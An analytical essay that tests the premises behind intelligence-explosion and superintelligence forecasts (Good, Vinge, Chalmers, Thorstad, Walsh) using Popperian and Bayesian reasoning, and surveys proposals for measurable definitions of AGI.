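# Testing the hypotheses behind AGI and superintelligence forecasts, and whether they show an inevitable trajectory

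## What the forecasts claim and what it takes to test a claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ultraintelligence, a term from 1965, describes a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, so it is defined by its effect rather than its abilities.

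Forecasts about AGI and superintelligence tend to describe the same sequence: AI capabilities keep improving, AI systems at some point do much of the work of improving AI, this carries them far past human ability, and the result transforms society. Some forecasters attach dates to the sequence, some attach probabilities, and some hold that it will happen whatever anyone decides. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object that the hypotheses behind the sequence still await an empirical test, and that distinguishing AGI from superintelligence and ultraintelligence is not enough to establish an inevitable trajectory. Evidence that appeared after the article was published could answer the first objection but not the second, which is about logic. Judging either objection requires knowing where the hypotheses came from and what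 would count as a test of one.

### Good's machine and what became of it

The argument behind most of these forecasts goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good wrote in the opening sentence that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design others better than itself. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human beings far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it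 more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes a loop in the passage that Good did not spell out. The design step has to repeat, with the first system creating a second and the second creating a third, and each has to be better at AI research as well as at everything else. Good's claims also vary in strength. He wrote that the machine *could* design better ones, that the explosion would *unquestionably* follow, and that the machine was *more probable than not* to be built. Later writers have not always preserved these distinctions.

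Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress so fast that existing models of the future would have to be discarded. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this point the Singularity, which became the idea's best-known name. He also added three routes besides AI proper: large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a wide public in two books, published in 1999 and 2005, with many plots of steeply rising curves. Hutter (2012), *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is sympathetic to the idea but warns, crediting the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that one has to be wary of how Kurzweil selected the data for those plots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*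 replaced Good's "ultraintelligence" with the word that most people now use.

For decades this was a topic for essays. It became a practical question for AI laboratories because their researchers began to use AI in AI research. Ord lists cases in which AI systems found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve existing ones. He calls these minor examples of partial automation, but adds that leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the work of building its successor, which would put Good's loop into practice.

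### Between a hypothesis and a prediction

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation is incompatible with it. His model case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry recounts, was Einstein's theory of relativity. The theory implied that massive bodies deflect light, which was highly improbable under Newtonian physics, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper contrasted this with the theories of Freud and Adler, which could accommodate any human behaviour, and with Marxism, which had made real predictions but whose followers added hypotheses to save it when those predictions failed. He therefore demanded that people specify in advance which observations would refute a theory.

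Popper's favourite examples were universal laws, which one genuine counter-instance can refute but no number of agreeing observations can prove. The reverse is true of an undated forecast such as "Someone will one day build a superintelligence". A single success would prove it, but no length of waiting could refute it. Adding a date makes the forecast refutable. Another writer had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge named a fixed window of calendar years instead of a distance from the present.

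Vinge also tried to describe what would happen if he was wrong. He might be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most people believe, or if Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines are correct. In that case, Vinge wrote, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. He thus published in advance the kind of refutation criterion Popper asked for.

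Hardware progress did not level off on schedule. In 2012 Hutter wrote that Moore's law, which he took to imply that computing resources double every year and a half, had held for fifty years. This gives Vinge little support, because his inference from "machines will never think" to "hardware will stop improving" depended on a further assumption. He assumed that hardware design would soon become too complex for engineers without thinking machines to help them. Someone who agrees with Searle that machines will never think can reject that assumption and consistently accept that hardware has kept improving.

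An assumption of this sort, needed to draw a prediction from a hypothesis, is called an auxiliary assumption. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that physicists can never test a hypothesis on its own, only as part of a group, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. On Duhem's account, a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong, but not which member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* entry illustrates the difficulty with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same approach and postulated a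 planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein later provided a satisfactory explanation.

Every test of an AI system has the same problem. Suppose the hypothesis is that a system can do a professional programmer's work, and the prediction is that it will repair most of a collection of real software faults. The prediction also depends on several auxiliary assumptions: that the faults resemble those programmers deal with, that the grading program accepts every correct repair, that the system has the tools a programmer would have, and that its training data did not include the answers. A believer can blame a low score on the grader or missing tools, a sceptic can attribute a high score to leaked answers, and either may be right.

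When a prediction fails and someone blames a supporting assumption instead of the hypothesis, that excuse can usually be tested too, and an excuse that yields no test of its own deserves distrust. Astronomers could point a telescope at the place where Neptune ought to be. An evaluator can correct the grader, write new problems that no system has seen, and run the test again. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to overturn a theory, and he thought that repeated tests usually show where the trouble lies.

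### How much an observation is worth

Falsifiability is also limited as a test because many AI forecasts are stated as probabilities. Good judged his machine "more probable than not", and no outcome strictly contradicts a claim of that form. Testing such a forecast requires measuring how much an observation should change a person's confidence in the hypothesis, rather than deciding whether the hypothesis has passed or failed.

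The central insight of Bayes' theorem, a formula for calculating conditional probabilities, is that data confirm a hypothesis when its truth makes those data probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem*. But the data may be just as probable if the hypothesis is false, so one needs both probabilities. *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, a chapter of the online textbook Skillful Reasoning, therefore divides the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The result is the likelihood ratio, which the textbook calls the Bayes factor. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence for or against the hypothesis, however impressive it may be otherwise.

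For example, suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 50% probability before seeing the evidence (the prior). They then observe something that had a 90% probability if the hypothesis is true and a 60% probability if it is false.

- The chance that the hypothesis is true and the observation occurs is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- The chance that the hypothesis is false and the observation occurs anyway is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
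- The observation has in fact occurred, so only these two cases remain, and the hypothesis is true in 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% of the total.

The observation had a 90% probability if the hypothesis was true and a 60% probability if it was false. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.5, so the successful prediction raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to just 60%. If the observation had a 10% probability under the alternative, the same success would have raised it to 90%.

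If the observation had not occurred, the remaining cases would have been 0.05 and 0.20, and confidence would have dropped to 20%, a larger change than the observation produced. When nearly everyone expects a prediction to come true, its failure can therefore greatly reduce confidence in the hypothesis, while its success adds very little.

Much of the news about AI progress is evidence of this weak kind. Suppose next year's systems score higher on mathematics problems than this year's. People who expect an intelligence explosion, people who think AI is an ordinary technology with years of improvement ahead, and people who expect improvement to stop a decade from now would all predict this. The higher score is evidence against the view that progress had already ended, but it does little to distinguish between the other three views.

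Many weak observations can add up if they are independent. Four independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the 50% to about 84%. But scores on different AI tests are seldom independent. If ten scores rise together because developers trained a larger model on more hardware, someone who already knew about the larger model has learned something closer to one fact than to ten.

Early data can barely distinguish exponential growth from growth that will level off. In the simplest model, a capability *A* grows exponentially, at a rate *kA* proportional to its present level. Ord points out that such growth is often only the beginning of an S-curve, whose rate is *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling at which growth stops. When *A* is at 1% of the ceiling, the subtracted term reduces growth by 1%, which no realistic measurement of AI capability would detect. The two models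 would predict practically the same data, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and even an excellent fit to the exponential would not show which model is right. When *A* reaches half the ceiling, the S-curve grows at half the exponential rate and the difference is easy to see, but by then the forecast is no longer early. Ord makes a similar point about hyperbolic growth, in which the model rises to infinity by a fixed date. The hyperbola might fit the real path very closely until growth nears some upper bound.

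Popper would have objected to the Bayesian treatment. He denied that science uses induction, and he valued theories that forbid a great deal, which makes them improbable at the outset. Still, he and the Bayesians recommend the same experiments. A prediction is "risky" in his sense if it is improbable under the rival view, so it gives a high likelihood ratio when it comes true. For AI forecasts, the practical advice is to ask what the best-informed opponent expected, because an observation that both sides expected is a weak test.

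### Four verdicts

A premise is testable if one can name an obtainable observation that would be markedly more likely if the premise were true than if it were false. "Markedly" has no exact threshold, but a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, while a ratio of 9 would shift most people's views. This definition allows four verdicts on any premise of a forecast, and the history of astronomy has examples of nearly all of them.

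1. *Tested and supported.* Someone has made an observation of the required kind, it favours the premise, and reasonable changes to the auxiliary assumptions do not reverse the result. The bending of light had this status after 1919.
2. *Tested with mixed results.* Tests exist but disagree, or their meaning depends on an auxiliary assumption that nobody has settled. Newton's mechanics was in this position once it had led astronomers to Neptune and failed them over Mercury.
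3. *Testable but not yet tested.* One can name the observation and explain how to get it, and nobody has got it. Einstein's prediction about light stood here until Eddington's observations.
4. *Not testable at present.* No obtainable observation would distinguish a world where the premise is true from one where it is false. Premises about what a machine far beyond human ability would go on to do are the obvious candidates, since there is no such machine to observe.

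The fourth verdict includes the words "at present" because a premise that can't be tested now may become testable later. Philosophers distinguish transient underdetermination, where the evidence available now fails to decide a question, from the permanent kind, where all possible evidence would fail. Most untestable premises about AI look transient, though for some of them the deciding observation may be the arrival of the system itself, which would be too late to serve as a warning. The verdict also doesn't mean that a premise is false or unlikely. Popper granted that untestable theories may be enlightening, and a person can have good reasons for believing something that no one can yet check.

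There is no fifth verdict for refuted premises, because a general premise usually survives the failure of its specific versions. Those versions do fail, especially the ones with dates, and their failures should be recorded. But the general premise then tends to return in a looser form, with a later date or a broader definition, and that form needs its own verdict. It may be an improvement, as the addition of an eighth planet was. Or it may be so loose that no observation could count against it, in which case it moves from the second verdict to the fourth.

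## Splitting the argument into premises and sorting them by testability

Writing a forecast as numbered premises lets a reader ask whether each line is true, whether it follows from earlier lines, and what observation would count against it. Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine is short enough to use as an example.

### What follows from Good's definition

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
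2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Line 4 is missing from Good's text. The philosopher David Chalmers added it when he restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that if people designed a machine that is better at design than they are, that machine can design one better than itself. With that addition, lines 1 to 5 are hard to fault. Someone could object that nothing can improve on a machine already at the limit of what is possible, but it would be odd if people reached that limit at the first attempt.

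Line 6 doesn't follow, because line 5 guarantees only one improvement, of unknown size and after an unknown time. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series in which the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor manages a 5% gain, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series can design a better one, so line 5 holds at every generation, yet the gains compound to a total of about 21%. If each generation gained 10% instead, intelligence would rise a hundredfold in 49 generations.

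Even then the explosion might be slow. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, but nearly five centuries at one a decade. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore needs a premise about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible and how long that takes.

The gap is easier to see in a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers credits to a teacher in a Berkeley audience in his reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass the teaching of any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept it. Chalmers objects that we may be unable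 to produce a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. A defender of Good can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in both respects. That may be right, but it is a claim about AI design and needs its own evidence.

### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

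1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters", roughly "unless something gets in the way", to every line of the argument. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows far more time than most forecasts do. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

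For the first step he relies mainly on brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers ought to be able to do it faster. In the later reply he made the evolutionary argument secondary, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Even if it did, any observers would find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded, so our own existence is poor evidence that the process is easy.

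The second step depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Brain emulation on its own isn't clearly extendible, since beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. He thinks machine learning is probably extendible.

The intelligence explosion depends on the third step. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. By definition, AIₙ creates each later system AIₙ₊₁, which is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every system in the series can produce the next, enough steps of at least δ will add up to AI++. The argument supports this condition with the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent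 systems.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that the definition of δ rules such a series out, because no step may be smaller than δ. This is correct, but the possibility of shrinking gains now becomes a reason to doubt that AIₙ₊₁ will exist, and only the proportionality thesis removes that doubt. Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. He also points out that the thesis needs to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only for as many steps as superintelligence requires.

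He offers little direct evidence. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. He later wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of "intelligence space", and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on them.

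Chalmers also concedes a good deal with the clause about defeaters. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguishes unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources, from a lack of motivation, as when people decide against building AI+ or AI+ systems decline to build successors. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) concluded that, on this argument, AI++ is "likely, but not quite inevitable", and that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

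The clause also makes the argument harder to test, because a defender can attribute a failed prediction to a defeater. Chalmers limits this by not counting every obstacle to superintelligence as a defeater, which would make his conclusion nearly trivial. But he admits that the line between bad circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry, and that resource limits could fall on either side. Suppose a laboratory has AI+ systems and a promising design for their successor, but can't get enough electricity to build it. A defender would call the shortage a defeater and keep the third premise, while a critic would say the premise had failed. The episode can test the premise only if they agree on which reading applies before the shortage occurs.

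### Thorstad on the growth premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes up the premise that Chalmers's commentators had neglected. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the growth that is supposed to follow.

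He objects that the Turing example is only one point on a curve, and a very early one, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design such a machine. Both objections seem right. A large early gain is about as probable if returns later collapse as if they hold up, so it is little evidence for either outcome.

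Thorstad then gives five reasons for doubting rapid, sustained growth. One is that the claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then slow down. A well-known 1960 model fitted world population growth up to that time and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if the hyperbolic trend continued.

The best reply is that growth has sped up sharply before. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before agriculture, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Two such jumps in human history show that a third is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Thorstad also argues against faster growth than Chalmers's conclusion requires. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years. Thorstad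 mentions this rate as too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion, but it would be more than fast enough for Chalmers, who allows decades for each step. The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore applies most strongly to people who promise superintelligence within months.

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad uses the same pattern against Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as

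rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the design effort applied and recalcitrance is the effort that a unit of improvement costs. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes in addition that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The rate is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence heads for infinity at a finite date, 18 months out in his example. His grounds are that capacity had been doubling every 18 months or so, in line with Moore's law, under roughly constant effort. But the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going by spending enormously more.

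This damages Bostrom's model, but the chip industry's history also contains the strongest answer to Thorstad. The doubling continued because research effort grew fast enough to offset falling productivity. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) lists the ability to copy software among AI's advantages, so an AI that succeeds as a researcher could quickly become thousands. Thorstad is right that copying researchers doesn't make the problems any easier. But progress also depends on the number of researchers, and whether that number grows faster than the difficulty of the problems is an empirical question.

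He next considers bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. One slow step in AI research, such as building a chip factory, could therefore limit overall progress. The limit holds as long as the slow step is necessary, but better designers may find a way round it. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI progress into one, so a bottleneck of this size would limit an explosion but still allow a very abrupt change.

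A similar question is how far computers are from their physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, and new factories cost billions. Hutter replies that existing computers are still so far from the limits set by physics that converting the planet's matter into the best possible computer would produce a vastly different world. He is probably right about the limits, but Thorstad's point concerns speed, and distant limits don't imply fast progress toward them. Chalmers himself notes that most feedback loops in nature die out for lack of resources.

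Thorstad's last reason, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves, is the most interesting for anyone designing a test. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, roughly 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

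Whether growth is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by roughly ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade shows linear growth in rating and exponential growth in its odds against a fixed opponent. The weather forecasts are still relevant, but "intelligence grows exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure intelligence.

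Together, the five reasons show that defenders of an explosion have assumed far more than they have supported, but not that the explosion won't happen. Thorstad's wording has moved toward this weaker claim. His working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", and the published version calls them "undersupported". But he still writes in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, which a lack of support for the hypothesis can't establish.

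### Superhuman machines without an explosion

Someone can doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect superhuman AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, written that year, he considers runaway growth improbable. He suggests that we might have to program much of the superhuman machine "painfully ourselves".

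Walsh first argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report Bostrom's answer that a machine thinking a million times faster than a human could do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. Acceleration won't give a system an ability it lacks altogether, but the forecasts concern a system that can already do AI research, and this much extra work would matter greatly for such a system.

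Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught people to distrust the idea that they are special, and that assuming we are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion assumes the conclusion. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the human level as special. But the argument for an explosion needs only some level at which systems can improve AI faster than people do, and Walsh allows that a tipping point may exist.

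Walsh counts among his strongest objections that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come from human engineers, not from better speech recognition. Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably Walsh's strongest objection, but replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people in every domain, including AI research. This repeats Good's line 3 and doesn't establish how large the gains would be. Walsh's observation is now dated, because AI systems have since found better training algorithms, as Ord's examples show. The distinction still holds, and it is a reason for evaluators to measure AI's effect on AI research directly instead of inferring it from scores on other tasks.

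On diminishing returns, Walsh notes that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system can improve for ever without exceeding double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking gains add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … That is true, but it gives little support to forecasts of rapid improvement, because the sum takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to pass 100. He makes a stronger argument when he suggests that a more capable system might also find more valuable improvements, in which case the gains need not shrink at all.

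Finally, Walsh observes that no amount of computing power will solve a provably undecidable problem, and that even exponential improvement won't be enough for some of the harder solvable ones. Yampolskiy seems to answer this sufficiently by pointing out that people can't solve those problems either, so a machine could greatly exceed people without solving them.

### Six premises, sorted

Walsh and Thorstad dispute claims about growth, Prinz focuses on defeaters, and the emulation argument addresses only whether machines can reach human-level intelligence. Most forecasts of superintelligence and its effects combine these separate issues in six premises. The last column of the table shows whether anyone can now make the observation that would determine if each premise is true.

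| Premise | What would count for it | What would count against it | Can anyone observe it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can match human cognition | One system does the full range of skilled people's mental work, including problems new to it | Some kinds of mental work stay far out of reach despite more data, more computing power and new methods | Largely. Evaluators can compare systems with people task by task, once they agree on which tasks matter |
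| Capabilities will keep improving | Systems do better on new tests and complete longer tasks, beyond the point where sceptics expected a stall | A long plateau across many unrelated tests while investment continues | Yes for each period as it ends; not for the years ahead |
| AI research can accelerate itself | AI assistance raises the rate of AI progress with staff and hardware unchanged, and better systems raise it further | Laboratories automate much of their research and progress doesn't speed up | Partly. A present speed-up is measurable; the returns over many rounds are not yet visible |
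| There is much room above human level | Systems far exceed the best people in many fields and go on gaining | Gains stop just above the best human performance, in fields where better answers exist | Only in narrow fields such as chess; not for general ability |
| Capability turns into social transformation | Output, employment or the pace of science changes sharply where people adopt capable AI | Systems succeed at demanding work for years while such figures barely move | Yes for existing systems; not for systems beyond them |
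| Nothing will stop the process | Development continues through shortages, disasters and serious attempts to halt it | A lasting halt, whatever its cause | Not as a whole. People can observe particular obstacles, but not the absence of all future ones |

Most rows combine a part that people can test now with a part that they can't, and forecasters often move from one to the other without saying so. For example, machines beat every human at chess, which shows that performance above the human level is possible in chess. In checkers, which researchers have solved, no amount of intelligence could improve on perfect play. Neither game shows how far performance could rise above the human level in scientific research or political persuasion.

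The row on social transformation also depends on an easily overlooked assumption that an ability that amplifies itself will improve the other abilities people care about. Chalmers warns that it may not, and calls this problem a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might grow explosively while the ability to solve scientific or social problems lags far behind. A laboratory could then find strong evidence that AI research accelerates itself and still learn little about the economy.

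### Crediting the whole or rejecting the whole

One common error is to test an easy premise and treat the result as support for the whole argument. For example, when new systems outperform old ones, someone announces that the forecasters were right, even though this result doesn't test the premises about returns and obstacles. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) warn that a detailed story about the future may be improbable even if each step is probable.

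Suppose that a forecast needs all six premises, and that a reader gives each of them an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Now suppose that new evidence makes one premise certain, that capabilities will keep improving. The chance that all six hold rises only to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the forecast is still more likely to fail than to succeed.

The opposite error is to reject the whole argument because one premise is untested. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who criticise sceptics of AI risk, collect examples of this in *AI Risk Skepticism*. One sceptic argues that an AI apocalypse depends on a chain of conditions, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. They call this incorrect because AI is already harmful, which misses the point, since present harms don't show that all the conditions will be met. The sceptic is right that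 one false condition would break this particular chain, but it is a mistake to treat a condition that might fail as one that has failed.

An untested premise should get a probability like any other. A reader who gives even odds to self-acceleration and 90% to each of the other five premises should put the whole argument at about 30%, which is well short of likely but too high to treat as zero. If self-acceleration turned out to be false, that would undermine only the forecasts that depend on it. Walsh's forecast does not, because he expects human engineers to build superhuman machines slowly.

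## Giving AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence measurable definitions

Nobody can estimate the probability that machines can match human cognition without first defining what counts as a match. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models already were AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics and perform a wide range of tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus would not use the term until AI equals the best human experts at ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. The three could agree on every published test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define it differently.

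### From a concept to a score

To measure a loose concept, researchers must choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the tools to allow, a way of combining the results and a passing score. Each choice makes the concept more definite but leaves out part of it. Psychologists call how well a test measures the intended ability its construct validity. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that a test of memory for historical events has poor validity if the system is allowed to search the internet, because the score then reflects how well it searches.

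The best-known attempt is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Modern language models pass some versions of it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the game tests human gullibility rather than machine intelligence. Most researchers no longer treat it as a test for AGI.

Simple chat programs were already fooling people in the 1960s, so critics could see the fault in the test decades before strong systems passed it. This makes it less likely that the test was rejected just because machines passed it. Other abandoned tests can be checked the same way. If researchers identified the fault only after a machine had passed, there is more reason to suspect that they changed the standard to avoid accepting the result.

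### Which tasks, and better than whom?

Some definitions are based on how many tasks a system can do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "Levels of AGI" that rate a system on performance and generality. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. To earn a level as a *general* system, a system has to perform that well on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The chess program Stockfish is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging AGI.

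Morris and colleagues use the word "skilled" to limit the comparison to people who have the relevant skill. Without that limit, a program that writes Hungarian badly would outperform 99% of humanity, because well over 99% of the world's people can't write it. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, instead compare systems with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and place the system in the human distribution for each. A system could be far above the median of this sample in mathematical problem solving but well below the median mathematician.

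Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. They explain that testers can show a system is not AGI by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, but can never show conclusively that it is AGI, because nobody can list every cognitive task. They suggest that once a system passes most of a large and growing set of tasks, including ones that testers add later, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. This rule is sensible, but it means that calling a system AGI depends on someone's judgement about when to stop looking for failures.

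### A profile of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues try to settle the list of required abilities in advance. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and make each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A system scores 100% if it can do all the specified tasks, many of which are easy for people, such as recalling the gist of a story the next day.

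By their assessment, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It got only 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have since replaced both models, but this unevenness matters for any definition that produces a single number.

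Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to each ability, while admitting that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, which the total would conceal. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem by varying how the ten scores combine. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the scores as fractions of full marks, a generalised average is

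*M* = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest abilities. The same GPT-5 test results yield 57% at *p* = 1 and about 49% at *p* = 0.5. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so the single zero for memory reduces the result to 0%. Someone who thinks a strength can make up for a weakness will prefer the ordinary average, while someone who thinks a mind is only as good as its worst component will prefer a low *p*.

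The profile leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and its examples are all in English. It also does not specify whether a system that performs only when prompted can count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises this ambiguity, which matters a great deal to a forecaster who expects AGI to run a company.

### Learning something new

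Scoring a system against a list of abilities measures what it can already do, and a developer can raise the score by training the system on similar material. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and how much experience it needed. By this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten.

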